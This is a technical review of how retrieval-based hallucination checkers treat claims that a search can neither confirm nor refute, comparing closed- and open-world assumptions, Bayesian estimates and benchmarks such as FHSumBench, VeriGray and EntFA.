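A search may find nothing because the knowledge base lacks the fact. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) lists several causes, including gaps in the documents that editors work from, material that exists only on paper, and editors' limited time. Editors also record very few true negative statements, because the number of them is practically endless, and this affects false claims in particular. An entry on Marie Curie is unlikely to state that she did not discover uranium, so a claim that she did may end up undecided rather than refuted.

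The search may have missed the fact, as happened with Zamfir Arbore's newspaper job.

The claim may be too vague to check. For example, PerplexityAI wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan "has donated money to various charities and organizations over the years". With no charity, sum or date, there is nothing specific to search for, and hardly any passage could refute the claim.

Finally, the thing described may not exist. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HADTest, a dataset of answers into which GPT-4o inserted errors. The example lists the "chromoflare device" among the great inventions of the 20th century. No pages describe this device because it was never invented, so a search will find nothing or something with a similar name.

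A program gets much the same result in all four cases. It can rule some of them out by trying different search terms, opening related pages, moving from Wikipedia to the web, or asking for a more specific claim. An empty result is worth interpreting only after those attempts, because until then it may only mean that the first query was poor.

### Closed and open worlds

Database researchers dealt with a similar problem long before language models. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, named two assumptions that a question-answering system can make about a statement it fails to prove:

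- **Closed-world assumption.** If nothing in the database proves the statement, the statement is false.
- **Open-world assumption.** If nothing in the database proves the statement or its negation, its truth is unknown.

Razniewski and colleagues illustrate the difference between the closed-world and open-world assumptions with a small database that lists Marie Curie as a citizen of Poland. A system answers "yes" under either assumption when asked whether she was Polish. When asked whether she was Australian, it answers "no" under the closed-world assumption and "unknown" under the open-world one.

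Imielinski (1999) calls the two assumptions "equally reasonable" ways to interpret a database. The better choice depends on the data. A company's payroll should list every employee, so someone who isn't on it doesn't work there. Wikidata isn't meant to list every American, so a person's absence from it is no evidence about their nationality.

Both assumptions fail if applied to everything. Under the open-world assumption, a database that contains only positive facts can never show that a claim is false. Under the closed-world assumption, every claim the database doesn't prove counts as false, which can produce contradictions. For example, if a page states that either the mayor or her deputy opened a bridge, it proves neither that the mayor opened it nor that the deputy did. The closed-world assumption then makes both claims false, which contradicts the page.

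Counting every unsupported claim as false requires a stronger assumption than Reiter's. Under his closed-world assumption, a claim is false if nothing in the entire database proves it. A fact-checker usually compares the claim with only a few retrieved passages, so we have to assume both that the knowledge base is complete and that the search found everything relevant in it. Search has improved since the first FEVER system, but the second assumption is still doubtful.

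### When absence is evidence

The practical answer is to treat some parts of a knowledge base as complete and the rest as open. Razniewski and colleagues call this a partial-closed world assumption and describe several signs that a part is complete.

A known total is the clearest evidence that a list is complete. If a reliable page gives 218 as the number of people who had won the Nobel Prize in Physics by a certain date, and the database lists 218 winners up to that date, then a physicist who isn't on the list had not won by then. Similarly, a search for an invented president of the European Commission finds nothing, but a complete list of presidents refutes the claim that this person held the office. For claims about offices and prizes, it therefore makes sense to search for the list as well as the person.

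Some properties, such as place of birth, have only one value, so an entry that gives Warsaw rules out every other city. This inference is riskier for other properties. The "partial completeness assumption" is that if a database records at least one value for a property, it records them all. In the Curie example, the database gives only her Polish citizenship, although she was also a citizen of Russia and France. A checker using this assumption would refute the true claim that she was French. FEVER's guideline for "Shakira is Canadian" avoids this mistake by requiring more explicit evidence.

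Popularity is another sign of completeness, since people with long Wikipedia pages tend to have complete entries. Razniewski and colleagues report experiments in which a program combined several such signs to predict whether a person's entry was complete for a given property. Its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 90% to 100% for nine of the ten properties tested. The exception was spouses, because it was still hard to predict whether someone had been married to anyone else.

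The contrast between the president and the councillor follows partly from Wikipedia's own rules. *WikiProject United States courts and judges/Notability* quotes the guideline on notable people, under which anyone who has held national or statewide office is presumed notable enough for a page. Being an elected local official "does not guarantee notability", although a local politician with significant press coverage can qualify. Meeting the guideline doesn't mean that anyone has written the page, so a state legislator from the 1870s may well not have one. For a recent head of state, a missing page is very strong evidence against the claim, provided that the search used the right spelling and the copy of Wikipedia isn't older than the election.

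The same distinction applies to details within a page. Min and colleagues counted the claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra* as an error because her Wikipedia page didn't mention the film and the film's page didn't mention her. This is good evidence against the claim, though not conclusive, because an actor can have a small uncredited part. They also counted the claim about Kang Ji-hwan's donations as an error because his page didn't mention any. That evidence is much weaker, since an actor's page is unlikely to record every gift to charity.

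### What existing checkers do

Most research designs don't separate false claims from those that couldn't be verified. In the dataset from Cao and colleagues, "non-factual" covers both invented details and details that nobody could trace. FActScore and OpenFActScore use "not supported" in the same way, and VeriGray's "Fabricated" class also combines false and undecided claims.

*RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) splits an answer into short claims, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and compares each claim with a reference text. It labels a claim "Entailment", "Contradiction" or, if the text is insufficient to decide, "Neutral". Users who want a single number can score these labels 1, −1 and 0 respectively.

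However, when Hu and colleagues compared RefChecker with other tools, they defined its "hallucination rate" as the share of claims that were contradicted or neutral. In this rate, "hallucination" means "not supported by the reference", and the distinction between the two labels disappears. The choice matters most where the reference is short. In one part of their test, language models answered questions from memory, and annotators compared the answers with a paragraph from Wikipedia. About 25% of claims contradicted the paragraph, and 1,818 of 3,319 (55%) were neutral. The hallucination rate is therefore about 25% if only contradictions count and roughly 80% if neutral claims do too. (The questions were deliberately hard, so neither figure describes ordinary use.)

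A third label also helps only if the judge uses it. Annotators marked 2,622 claims in the full test as neutral. The language model Claude 2, as judge, correctly labeled only 226 (9%) of them as neutral, calling 1,830 contradictions and 566 supported. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the model relying on its own knowledge instead of the reference. Claude 2 is long out of date, but the result is a good reason to test any new judge separately on neutral claims, since overall accuracy can hide this failure.

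*JointCQ* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses three labels: "Correct", "Hallucinated" and "Unverifiable". The program writes a Google query for each claim, collects ten search snippets, and has the language model Qwen3-14B judge the claim against them. The model's instructions make the third label rare. If the snippets are relevant to the claim but don't support it, the model must answer "Hallucination". It may choose the third label only if the snippets are irrelevant, and "only when absolutely necessary".

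The verdict then depends on how relevant the search results are. Suppose a claim about a real councillor is true but appears nowhere online. If the search returns the council's home page, the judge should mark the claim as a hallucination, meaning false content. If it returns pages about a different town, the claim is unverifiable, which Xu and colleagues' main scoring counts as no hallucination. A better search engine could therefore cause this true claim to be marked as a hallucination.

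Annotators who labelled 100 claims under the same guidelines found only 7 unverifiable, compared with 42% inconclusive in Song and colleagues' study. The claims and searches differed, but the narrow definition of the third label probably explains much of the gap. The judge agreed with the annotators on 91.4% of the other 93 claims. This agreement shows that the judge can follow the guidelines, but not that claims marked "Hallucination" are false.

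In an October 2026 study that tested six models as judges of several types of hallucination, Liu and colleagues applied two rules to the same answers. Under the prompt for "factual contradiction", a claim counts only if reliable evidence establishes that it is false, so a "merely unsupported" claim doesn't count. Under the prompt for "factual fabrication", a concrete claim counts if available reliable sources can't substantiate it. A true detail that can't be traced to such a source would therefore count as a fabrication but not as a contradiction.

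Separating the two questions is sensible, but "fabrication" is a misleading name for a class that can include true claims. The judge models also had no search tool or retrieved passages for these two tasks, so whether sources were "available" depended in practice on what each model had retained from training.

| Design | Verdict if nothing settles the claim | Counted as an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Non-factual | Yes |
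| FActScore and *OpenFActScore* | Not supported | Yes |
| RefChecker | Neutral | Yes in the hallucination rate; 0 on the optional scale |
| JointCQ, relevant search results | Hallucination | Yes |
| JointCQ, irrelevant search results | Unverifiable | No |
| Liu and colleagues, contradiction prompt | Not a contradiction | No |
| Liu and colleagues, fabrication prompt | Fabrication, if the claim is concrete | Yes |

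These conventions also affect how well a checker appears to work. If annotators label every untraceable detail as false, a checker that follows the same rule gets credit for each one, even when the detail is true, so the test can't show whether the rule is good.

### How likely is an undecided claim to be true?

Bayes' theorem gives the answer if three quantities are known. Let *p* be the share of neutral claims that are true, *s* the chance that the search finds support for a true one, and *r* the chance that it finds a refutation of a false one. To keep the calculation simple, assume that the search never supports a false claim or refutes a true one. It then finds nothing for a share 1 − *s* of true claims and a share 1 − *r* of false ones, so

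P(true given nothing found) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)].

The table gives an example with 2,000 neutral claims in each setting. The values *s* = 0.55 and *r* = 0.30 are made up, but the two values of *p* are close to the shares for Cao and colleagues' entities (0.51) and Maynez and colleagues' whole summaries (0.07).

| | *p* = 0.51 | *p* = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| True, support found | 561 | 77 |
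| False, refutation found | 294 | 558 |
| True, nothing found | 459 | 63 |
| False, nothing found | 686 | 1,302 |
| **Share of undecided claims that are true** | **0.40** | **0.05** |

Counting undecided claims as false is therefore wrong 40% of the time in the first setting and 5% of the time in the second, although the search works equally well in both. A developer may find that the rule works very well on a weak model that invents most of its additions, then apply it to a better model, where it works poorly.

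Equivalently, an empty search multiplies the odds that a claim is true by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *r*), which is 0.64 here. If *s* and *r* are equal, the factor is 1 and the empty result is no evidence either way. If *r* is larger than *s*, finding nothing makes the claim more likely to be true.

That last case is common for negative claims. Suppose a summary states that a well-known businessman has never held public office. If the claim is false, his Wikipedia page will probably list the office. If it is true, the page probably won't mention public office. The next table uses made-up values for this claim and for the two officials, with *p* = 0.51 throughout so that only the search differs. For the officials, the false claims are about people who don't exist, so *r* is 0 if the search looks only for their names.

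| Claim | *s* | *r* | P(true given nothing found) |
|---|---|---|---|
| This person is a head of state | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| This person is a town councillor | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 |
| This businessman has never held public office | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Real values of *r* may often be lower than the 0.30 in the first example. In Song and colleagues' sample, the search results contradicted only 6% of the claims they didn't support. Some of the unsupported claims were presumably true, so 6% understates *r*, but if *r* were 0.06, the result for *p* = 0.51 would fall from 0.40 to 0.33.

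The value of *p* also varies with the subject. Min and colleagues found that Wikipedia supported about 80% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies of the most frequently mentioned people and 16% for the rarest. They attribute the drop to rare people appearing less often in training data, though shorter Wikipedia pages could explain part of it. A claim about an obscure person may well be false even when an empty search is almost no evidence against it. A single value of *p* would hide this variation, so a developer should estimate *p*, *s* and *r* separately for different kinds of claim, using a sample checked by hand against more than one knowledge base.

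### Deleting, flagging or asking a person

The earlier rule for deleting neutral claims still applies, with *p* replaced by *q*, the probability that an undecided claim is true. Deletion is better if *F*/*T*, the harm from keeping a false claim divided by the harm from deleting a true one, exceeds *q*/(1 − *q*). With *p* = 0.51, this threshold was about 1.05 before the search. After an empty search, it falls to 0.67, so deletion is easier to justify but still not always right. With *p* = 0.07, it falls to 0.05.

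Another problem with penalising undecided claims during training is that the model adapts to the penalty. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier on their labels and used its predictions to train a summarisation program, giving it a negative reward for each entity classified as non-factual. The labels also counted untraceable entities as non-factual, so such a program could learn to avoid true details that are hard to look up. Without a penalty, however, a model can do well by writing vague claims that nobody can refute, like the one about Kang Ji-hwan's donations.

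A checker that abstains avoids guessing whether a claim is true. In a summary, this could mean keeping the claim with a visible note that no source was found, though readers may ignore these notes if there are too many. In an evaluation, it means leaving the claim out of the score. This made little difference for JointCQ, where excluding 16 of 1,000 answers raised accuracy from 74.2% to 75.0%. The difference would be much larger if 42% of claims were undecided, and a checker could then improve its score by declining the hard ones. An evaluation that leaves out undecided claims should therefore report how many there were.

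Another option is to send doubtful cases to a second model. Liu and colleagues tested this with "decision models", which choose from fixed labels and give each a probability instead of writing text. The best chain of three such models detected fabrication with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on good and bad answers) of 84.6%, compared with 82.1% for the larger model GPT-6 Sol. The chain cost at most 3.3% as much, though GPT-6 Sol cost only about 0.2 cents per answer.

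This costs little to run, but a second model that sees no new evidence can correct only the first model's misreadings or gaps in memory, and can't fill a gap in the knowledge base. The chain also passes on only the answers a model is least confident in, and confidence is an imperfect guide to accuracy. GPT-6 Luna, the first model in the fabrication chain, made 47% of its errors across all tasks with a stated confidence of at least 90%.

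A person can look for new evidence, but this costs more. If a review costs *H* and always settles the claim, it is worthwhile when *H* is less than both the expected cost of deleting the claim, *qT*, and that of keeping it, (1 − *q*)*F*. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have people check a biography with 26 to 41 facts, or roughly 10 to 15 cents per fact. At 15 cents and *q* = 0.40, a review is worthwhile if losing a true claim costs more than about 38 cents and keeping a false one costs more than 25 cents. At *q* = 0.05, losing a true claim would have to cost more than $3, because most reviews would only confirm that a false claim is false.

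Reviewing these claims probably costs more than Min and colleagues' annotation did, since their annotators only had to consult Wikipedia. A search has already failed to settle the claims that reach a reviewer here, so checking them may take a phone call to a town hall or a visit to an archive, and the reviewer may still find nothing. It therefore makes sense to reserve human review for claims that could be dangerous to keep if false and to leave out if true, such as a diagnosis in a patient's summary.

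## How well do retrieval-based checks separate true neutral claims from false ones?

In published tests, retrieval-based checks correctly label most false neutral claims but fewer than half of the true ones, and retrieval adds little to a strong judging model. The two benchmarks that address the question most directly are FHSumBench and VeriGray. *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced FHSumBench, on which GPT-4o with the best retrieval method correctly labeled about 83% of summaries with a false addition and 44% of those with a true one. On VeriGray, a dataset of sentences generated by newer models, retrieval raised GPT-5's balanced accuracy from 82.5% to 83.6%, but that figure excludes true neutral claims.

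### Inserting true and false descriptions

Qi and colleagues considered the sets of summaries labelled by Maynez and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues too small and too unbalanced to use as a test. In their filtered version of the Maynez set, 92% of the summaries had false additions. They therefore took news summaries that annotators had marked as correct and inserted additions automatically.

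A program uses language software to find the people, places and organisations in a summary, then takes a short description of one of them from Wikidata. It inserts that description to make a true addition, or a randomly chosen description of something else to make a false one. One summary reports that a woman charged with murder is in custody at a hospital in Belfast. The true version adds "a city of the United Kingdom" after "Belfast", and the false version adds "a city in America".

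The benchmark has 1,336 summaries, of which 501 have a true addition, 410 have a false one and 425 have none. For each summary, a judge decides whether the article supports it and whether it is true. "Unsupported but true" counts as a true addition, "unsupported and false" as a false addition, and "supported and true" as no addition.

Some summaries labeled "no addition" may in fact contain true additions. Part of the material comes from the dataset by Cao and colleagues, in which BART had already made many true additions, and Qi and colleagues describe removing only the false ones.

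### Four ways to add evidence

Qi and colleagues first had language models judge the summaries with only the article to go on. They then compared four retrieval designs:

1. **Combined scores.** A source checker, WeCheck or AlignScore, decides whether the summary contains an addition. If it does, a world checker decides whether the addition is true. The world checker is either FActScore, which uses Wikipedia, or FacTool, which uses Google Search.
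2. **Knowledge retrieval.** A language model splits the summary into claims, and the program collects background on the entities in them. The judge reads all of this together with the article.
3. **Concurrent retrieval.** The model writes a search query for each claim. The program uses the query to find the most relevant passage in the article and the most relevant one in the knowledge base.
4. **Reflection retrieval.** The program searches the article first. The model then states in one short sentence what information is still missing, and the program searches the knowledge base for that.

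The difference between the last two lies in the second query. Let *R*(*e* | *q*) be the relevance of passage *e* to query *q*. For a claim *c* with query *q*, concurrent retrieval selects

- from the article *D*: *e*_D = the passage with the highest *R*(*e* | *q*)
- from the knowledge base *K*: *e*_K = the passage with the highest *R*(*e* | *q*).

Reflection retrieval keeps the first step but replaces *q* in the second with a new query, *q*′, which the model writes after reading *c* and *e*_D. In the Juncker example, the article would not establish what post he held, so *q*′ might be "What post did Juncker hold in September 2015?"

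Both designs judge each claim separately and then combine the verdicts. A summary counts as a false addition if any of its claims is judged to be one, and as a true addition if it has at least one true addition and no false ones. A single wrong rejection can therefore mislabel the whole summary. If a summary contains five true claims and the judge wrongly rejects each with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, the summary will count as false 41% of the time.

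### What retrieval changed

The table shows how often each method chose the right class. The average is calculated from the three class accuracies, and the last column has the F1 scores that Qi and colleagues report.

| Method | True addition | False addition | No addition | Average | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 32% | 34% | 30% | 32% | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o, article only | 41% | 95% | 51% | 62% | 0.46 |
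| Best combined score (FacTool, AlignScore) | 7% | 74% | 80% | 54% | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o, knowledge retrieval | 25% | 97% | 68% | 64% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o, concurrent retrieval | 48% | 83% | 48% | 59% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o, reflection retrieval | 44% | 83% | 65% | 64% | 0.50 |

Averaged over the benchmark's three classes, GPT-4o's recall without retrieval is 62%, nearly twice the chance level, and reflection retrieval adds only two points. By F1, GPT-4o alone is not far above chance and reflection retrieval does somewhat better, but the reported scores are not all on the same scale. GPT-4o's reported recall without retrieval, 0.465, is the sum of its three class accuracies divided by four, whereas the recall for random labels is the sum divided by three. The fourth class is probably "supported but false", which a judge can choose but which applies to no summary in the benchmark.

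Even those two points are uncertain, because some summaries were probably left out of the count. The accuracies for GPT-4o with reflection retrieval don't correspond to whole numbers of summaries in classes of 501, 410 and 425.

The first two columns matter most for telling true additions from false ones. Averaged over those two classes, GPT-4o scored 68% with the article only, 65% with concurrent retrieval and 63% with reflection retrieval. Both retrieval methods made it slightly better at recognising true additions, but the share of false additions it got wrong rose from 5% to 17%.

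Other models gained more. For Qwen2.5-72B, reflection retrieval raised accuracy on true additions from 18% to 48% and lowered it on false ones from 94% to 81%. Llama 3 8B's F1 rose from 0.33 to 0.46. Larger models had little advantage once they had retrieved evidence. With reflection retrieval, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.49 and Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.50. EntFA, an older method that uses no retrieval, did no better than chance.

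### Why true additions are the hardest class

To label a true addition correctly, the judge has to decide both that the article doesn't support it and that it is true. Qi and colleagues found that judges tend to treat unsupported text as false, which mislabels true additions but not false ones. The opposite mistake is also common, because a judge may treat a familiar fact as if the article contained it.

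One summary of an article about a family health study described Scotland as "home nation of the United Kingdom", which is true but not in the article. Given only the article, GPT-4o correctly labelled the summary unsupported but wrongly labelled it false. When given three worked examples, it labelled the summary true but wrongly labelled it supported. Concurrent and reflection retrieval both isolated the claim about Scotland and identified it as true but absent from the article.

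Qi and colleagues also examined 30 errors that GPT-4o made when told to think step by step, an instruction that lowered its accuracy on true additions to 22%. In 19 cases, it labelled the summary "no addition", relying on its own knowledge or assuming that the article supported the inserted text. In 9 cases, it labelled the addition false for lack of evidence. The other 2 were reasoning errors. Concurrent retrieval corrected 9 of the 19 missed additions, and reflection retrieval corrected 11.

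A judge that mistakes a true addition for part of the article fails the source check, but an editor who acts on its verdict will still keep a true statement. If the 30 errors are typical, GPT-4o rejected only about 23% of true additions as false in this setting. It correctly labelled 94% of the false ones. It was therefore much better at judging truth than the three-class scores suggest, although the estimate rests on a small sample and the false additions were easy to spot.

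### Whose knowledge the judge retrieved

Real knowledge bases performed poorly in this test. FActScore's Wikipedia lookup found relevant knowledge for only 55.2% of the entities in the benchmark, and Wikidata matched 35.9%, even with alternative names. Since the inserted descriptions came from Wikidata, at least some of its misses must have occurred because the lookup didn't match a name to its entry, not because the data was missing.

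Qi and colleagues got around this by having GPT-4o write a short, encyclopedia-like description of every entity and using these as the knowledge base. They checked 50 descriptions and found 94% accurate. The errors included descriptions that didn't fit the context, invented details about little-known people and companies, and facts from the wrong period. For a text from 2016, for example, GPT-4o described Donald Trump as the 45th president, an office he did not yet hold.

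GPT-4o "with retrieval" was thus largely relying on descriptions generated from its own knowledge. If it is wrong about an entity, the description and the verdict may repeat the same error. Llama 3 8B may have gained more because the same descriptions came from a much stronger model.

When Llama used Wikidata instead, its F1 with reflection retrieval fell from 0.46 to 0.31. That probably overstates the drop, because 0.46 is the harmonic mean of Llama's average precision and recall, and the same formula gives 0.39 for Wikidata. Both Wikidata figures are close to the 0.33 Llama scored with only the article. Letting the model search until it reached a firm verdict lowered the score to 0.42, because the model tended to overcorrect. Retrieving three passages instead of one made almost no difference.

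The combined scores, which used real sources, recognised between 7% and 25% of the true additions. These low rates may understate how well a source check followed by a world check can work, because the world checkers appear to have scored the whole summary rather than only the additions. A news event that Wikipedia doesn't mention would then count against a summary whose one addition is true.

### Additions that nobody would write

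Every addition in FHSumBench has the same form, a descriptive phrase after a name. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on this pattern could do well on the benchmark without being good at the general task, and that the benchmark doesn't cover invented events.

The random choice of false descriptions is a more serious weakness. A random description could label Jean-Claude Juncker a football club, which any judge would reject without looking him up. A language model is far more likely to write "Vice-President", a plausible error that a search might catch. Since GPT-4o recognised 95% of the false additions with only the article, retrieval had very little room to improve results for that class.

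Qi and colleagues also tested the methods on summaries from Maynez and colleagues, in which summarisation programs had produced the additions. Given only the article, GPT-4o recognised 50% of the true additions and 84% of the false ones. It recognised 0% and 87% with concurrent retrieval, and 2% and 90% with reflection retrieval. Retrieval therefore brought its results closer to the 0% and 100% that would come from calling every addition false. Even so, the reported F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.45 with reflection retrieval.

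The set has only about 70 summaries with true additions, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but a fall from half to almost none is unlikely to be due to chance. It probably happened because GPT-4o's descriptions explain what an entity is, while the additions often concern events. The judge was also told to use only the retrieved evidence, so it couldn't confirm an event that the evidence didn't mention.

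### VeriGray's classes

VeriGray, from 2025, uses additions that language models made unprompted. Annotators labelled about 2,000 sentences from summaries by models up to GPT-5, whose prompt told them to rely solely on the passage. With *D* for the source, *W* for knowledge of the world and *s* for the sentence, the classes are:

| Class | Condition | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | *D* states *s*, perhaps in other words | 61% |
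| Implicitly-Supported | *D* entails *s* without stating it | 13% |
| Out-Dependent | *D* does not entail *s*, but *D* and *W* together do | 9% |
| Fabricated | *D* does not contradict *s*, and neither *D* nor *W* establishes it | 12% |
| Contradicting | *D* entails not-*s* | about 3% |
| Ambiguous | *D* or *s* has several readings that lead to different labels | under 1% |
| No-Fact | *s* makes no factual statement | the rest |

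A true neutral claim falls under "Out-Dependent". For instance, one article about the Booker Prize mentions that it is the prize's 46th year but not the calendar year, and the summary calls it the 2014 prize. A reader can confirm this by combining the article with the prize's history. In an earlier dataset, all the annotators had marked this summary sentence as consistent with the article, which shows how easily people overlook such additions.

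If the neutral sentences are those labeled "Out-Dependent" or "Fabricated", about 43% of them are true. This is a cautious estimate, since "Fabricated" includes sentences that nobody could confirm. The share varies widely between models. For GPT-5, 16% of sentences were Out-Dependent or Ambiguous, and 6% were Fabricated or Contradicting. Ambiguous sentences are rare, so roughly 70% or more of GPT-5's neutral sentences were true. Under the earlier rule for deletion, removing all of GPT-5's neutral sentences would make sense only if keeping a false sentence does at least two and a half times as much harm as losing a true one. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, 32% of sentences were Fabricated or Contradicting.

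### GPT-5 with and without saved pages

In the main VeriGray test, a judge must separate supported sentences from Fabricated and Contradicting ones. Balanced accuracy here is the average of the judge's accuracy on each of the two groups.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Bad sentences flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with retrieved pages | 83.6% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 71.0% | 69.8% |
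| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3% | 64.7% | 68.1% |
| Lynx 70B, trained to detect unsupported text | 66.1% | 38.7% | 54.2% |
| MiniCheck 7B, trained as a source checker | 60.8% | 25.7% | 55.4% |

Retrieval reduced GPT-5's false alarms but hardly helped it find bad sentences. The percentages imply that the test contains 300 bad sentences. GPT-5 flagged 213 of them without retrieval and 216 with it. The number of supported sentences it wrongly flagged fell from about 92 to about 72.

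This test leaves out Out-Dependent sentences, so a judge could score 100% even if it couldn't tell a true neutral claim from a false one. The results for each class are more relevant and less encouraging. All the general-purpose models in the test missed most Out-Dependent sentences. GPT-5 mainly labelled them as supported, even with retrieved pages, as GPT-4o often did on FHSumBench. Retrieval made GPT-5's "Out-Dependent" label considerably more precise but did not help it recognise more of these sentences.

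One overall measure that does include them ranks the classes from Contradicting to Explicitly-Supported and gives the percentage of sentence pairs that a judge puts in the wrong order, with ties counting as half. A judge that accepts everything gets 50%. Judges can only accept or reject, so even a perfect judge would tie many pairs and get about 17% with the class shares above. GPT-5 got 32.1% without retrieval and 31.9% with it.

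The retrieval task was easier than an open web search. GPT-5's evidence came only from 3,030 passages of web pages that annotators had saved while checking Out-Dependent sentences. They had saved each page because it was relevant to a true addition. An open search has to find such a page among everything else on the web, and it may return pages that repeat an error.

In another respect, the setup was harder than necessary. The program used the sentence itself as the query, ranked passages with BM25 and gave GPT-5 the top three. GPT-5 could not rephrase the query, follow a link or search again after a poor result. A good web search could therefore achieve a larger or smaller gain than the 1.1 points observed.

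GPT-5 was also used in a small way to prepare the labels. It was one of five models whose disagreements with the annotators led to a second review of the labels, which may have moved some of them towards GPT-5's answers. Sentences labelled Out-Dependent or Ambiguous did not go through this review.

### Why the two scores can't be compared directly

An F1 of 0.50 on one benchmark and a balanced accuracy of 83.6% on the other might suggest that checkers improved enormously within a year. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, warn against this kind of reading. They treat a score as a property of the detector and the benchmark together, and argue that scores from different benchmarks are directly comparable only if the labels, units, metrics and examples are sufficiently compatible. FHSumBench and VeriGray differ in nearly all of these:

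| | FHSumBench | VeriGray |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the additions | Inserted by a program | Written by language models |
| Unit | Whole summary | Sentence |
| True additions | 501 of 1,336 summaries | About 9% of sentences |
| False additions | Random descriptions | False or unconfirmed statements |
| Evidence | Descriptions by GPT-4o | Pages that annotators had saved |
| Main score | F1 over three classes | Balanced accuracy over two merged classes |
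| True additions in the main score | Yes | No |

FHSumBench is the better test of whether a judge can distinguish the three cases, because it has many examples of each. VeriGray has more realistic sentences, but its main score measures something else. The additions that matter most in practice are plausible errors such as "Vice-President". FHSumBench has few of them, and VeriGray groups them with statements that may be true but that nobody could confirm.

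### Newer models and newer datasets

GPT-4o and GPT-5 are much weaker than the models of late 2026. A current model would probably confuse "true" with "supported by the article" less often, and it can run several searches and open the pages it finds. Neither benchmark measures how much these improvements help. The mix of claims to be checked has probably changed too, since stronger models may make fewer obvious errors, so that a larger share of their errors are subtle.

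Newer studies fill only part of this gap. Liu and colleagues' four checkers in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* did not all rank the same model first, and the study has no human labels for individual neutral claims, so it can't show which checker was right. Valjakka and colleagues labelled whole answers and didn't systematically record how often their annotators had to look beyond the reference, so the neutral claims can't be separated out in their data.

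*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) has labels that come closer to separating true neutral claims from false ones. Its annotators first compared each sentence of an answer with the supporting documents, then judged separately whether it was correct. This gives four classes, including "Unfaithful but Correct" and "Unfaithful and Incorrect", but the unfaithful classes mix neutral sentences with contradicted ones.

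*Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii et al., 2025) provides the most informative of the newer datasets. Four small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each answered 76 questions using three Wikipedia passages. The models were prompted to take as many details from their own knowledge as from the passages, which encourages neutral claims. A version of GPT-4o with web search then labelled each claim as faithful or unfaithful to the passages, and as true, false or unverifiable. People reviewed every claim it labelled false or unverifiable.

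That review also served as a test of the web search. The "true" labels were right 90% of the time, but the "false" and "unverifiable" labels were right only about 40% of the time. For the answers by Llama 3B, the automatic labels were 78% accurate overall. If all three figures describe the same claims, and each wrong label should have been the opposite one, 100 claims would divide roughly like this:

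| Label from the web search | Claim is true | Claim is false or unverifiable |
|---|---|---|
| True | 68 | 8 |
| False or unverifiable | 14 | 10 |

The search would then accept 68 of the 82 true claims and reject 10 of the 18 others. More than half of its rejections would be mistakes, partly because true claims were much more common. These figures cover all claims, including those the passages supported, so results for neutral claims alone may well be worse.

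Human review raised the accuracy for Llama 3B's answers from 78% to 91%. Fadeeva and colleagues then dropped the claims that remained unverifiable, so the finished dataset can test whether a checker separates true claims from false ones, but not whether it correctly returns "undecided".

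## Can a model's own knowledge replace the search?

A model's own knowledge can often replace the search for well-documented facts. The best models of late 2026 correctly answer nearly 80% of a set of difficult factual questions without searching, and judging a claim is usually easier than producing the answer. Memory is a poor substitute for searching when a claim is about recent events, obscure people or private matters. It is also less reliable than its average accuracy suggests when the model judging the claim and the model that wrote it learned from much the same text.

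### EntFA: predictability as a sign of truth

Cao and colleagues built a method called EntFA to separate true additions from false ones without searching. It measures how predictable each entity in a summary is, with and without the source. For an entity *e*, the rest of the summary *c* and the source *D*:

- **Prior probability.** *p*_prior(*e*) = P(*e* | *c*), the probability that a language model fills the gap in the summary with *e* when it sees only the summary.
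- **Posterior probability.** *p*_pos(*e*) = P(*e* | *c*, *D*), the same probability when the model also sees the source.

For a name of several words, the program multiplies the probabilities of the parts. Suppose a model gives "Jean-Claude" a probability of 0.40 and then "Juncker" 0.95. The prior for the full name is then 0.38. Given the article, these probabilities might rise to 0.90 and 0.99, for a posterior of 0.89. For the false name "Jean-Marc Juncker", the prior might be 0.001 and the posterior 0.02.

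A nearest-neighbour classifier uses these numbers to find the *k* human-labelled entities closest to the new entity, then gives it the majority label. EntFA uses *k* = 20 and a third feature, whether the entity appears in the source. This invented example uses *k* = 3 and straight-line distance, and none of the entities appears in its source.

| Labelled entity | Prior | Posterior | Label | Distance to "Jean-Claude" | Distance to "Jean-Marc" |
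|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.85 | True | **0.09** | 0.88 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.80 | True | **0.11** | 0.90 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.70 | False | **0.26** | 0.71 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.05 | False | 0.91 | **0.04** |
| E | 0.01 | 0.10 | False | 0.87 | **0.08** |
| F | 0.05 | 0.15 | True | 0.81 | **0.14** |

The classifier labels "Jean-Claude Juncker" true by two votes to one, and "Jean-Marc Juncker" false by the same margin. It can go wrong when the model assigns a high probability to a false name, as with entity C, or a low probability to a true one, as with entity F, perhaps because that person is little known.

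On its own test data, EntFA correctly classified 91% of entities as true or false, compared with 81% for the word-overlap rule. Many of these entities were easy cases that the source supported. In a separate test with three labels (supported, true addition and false addition), EntFA identified 85% of the true additions but only 56% of the false ones.

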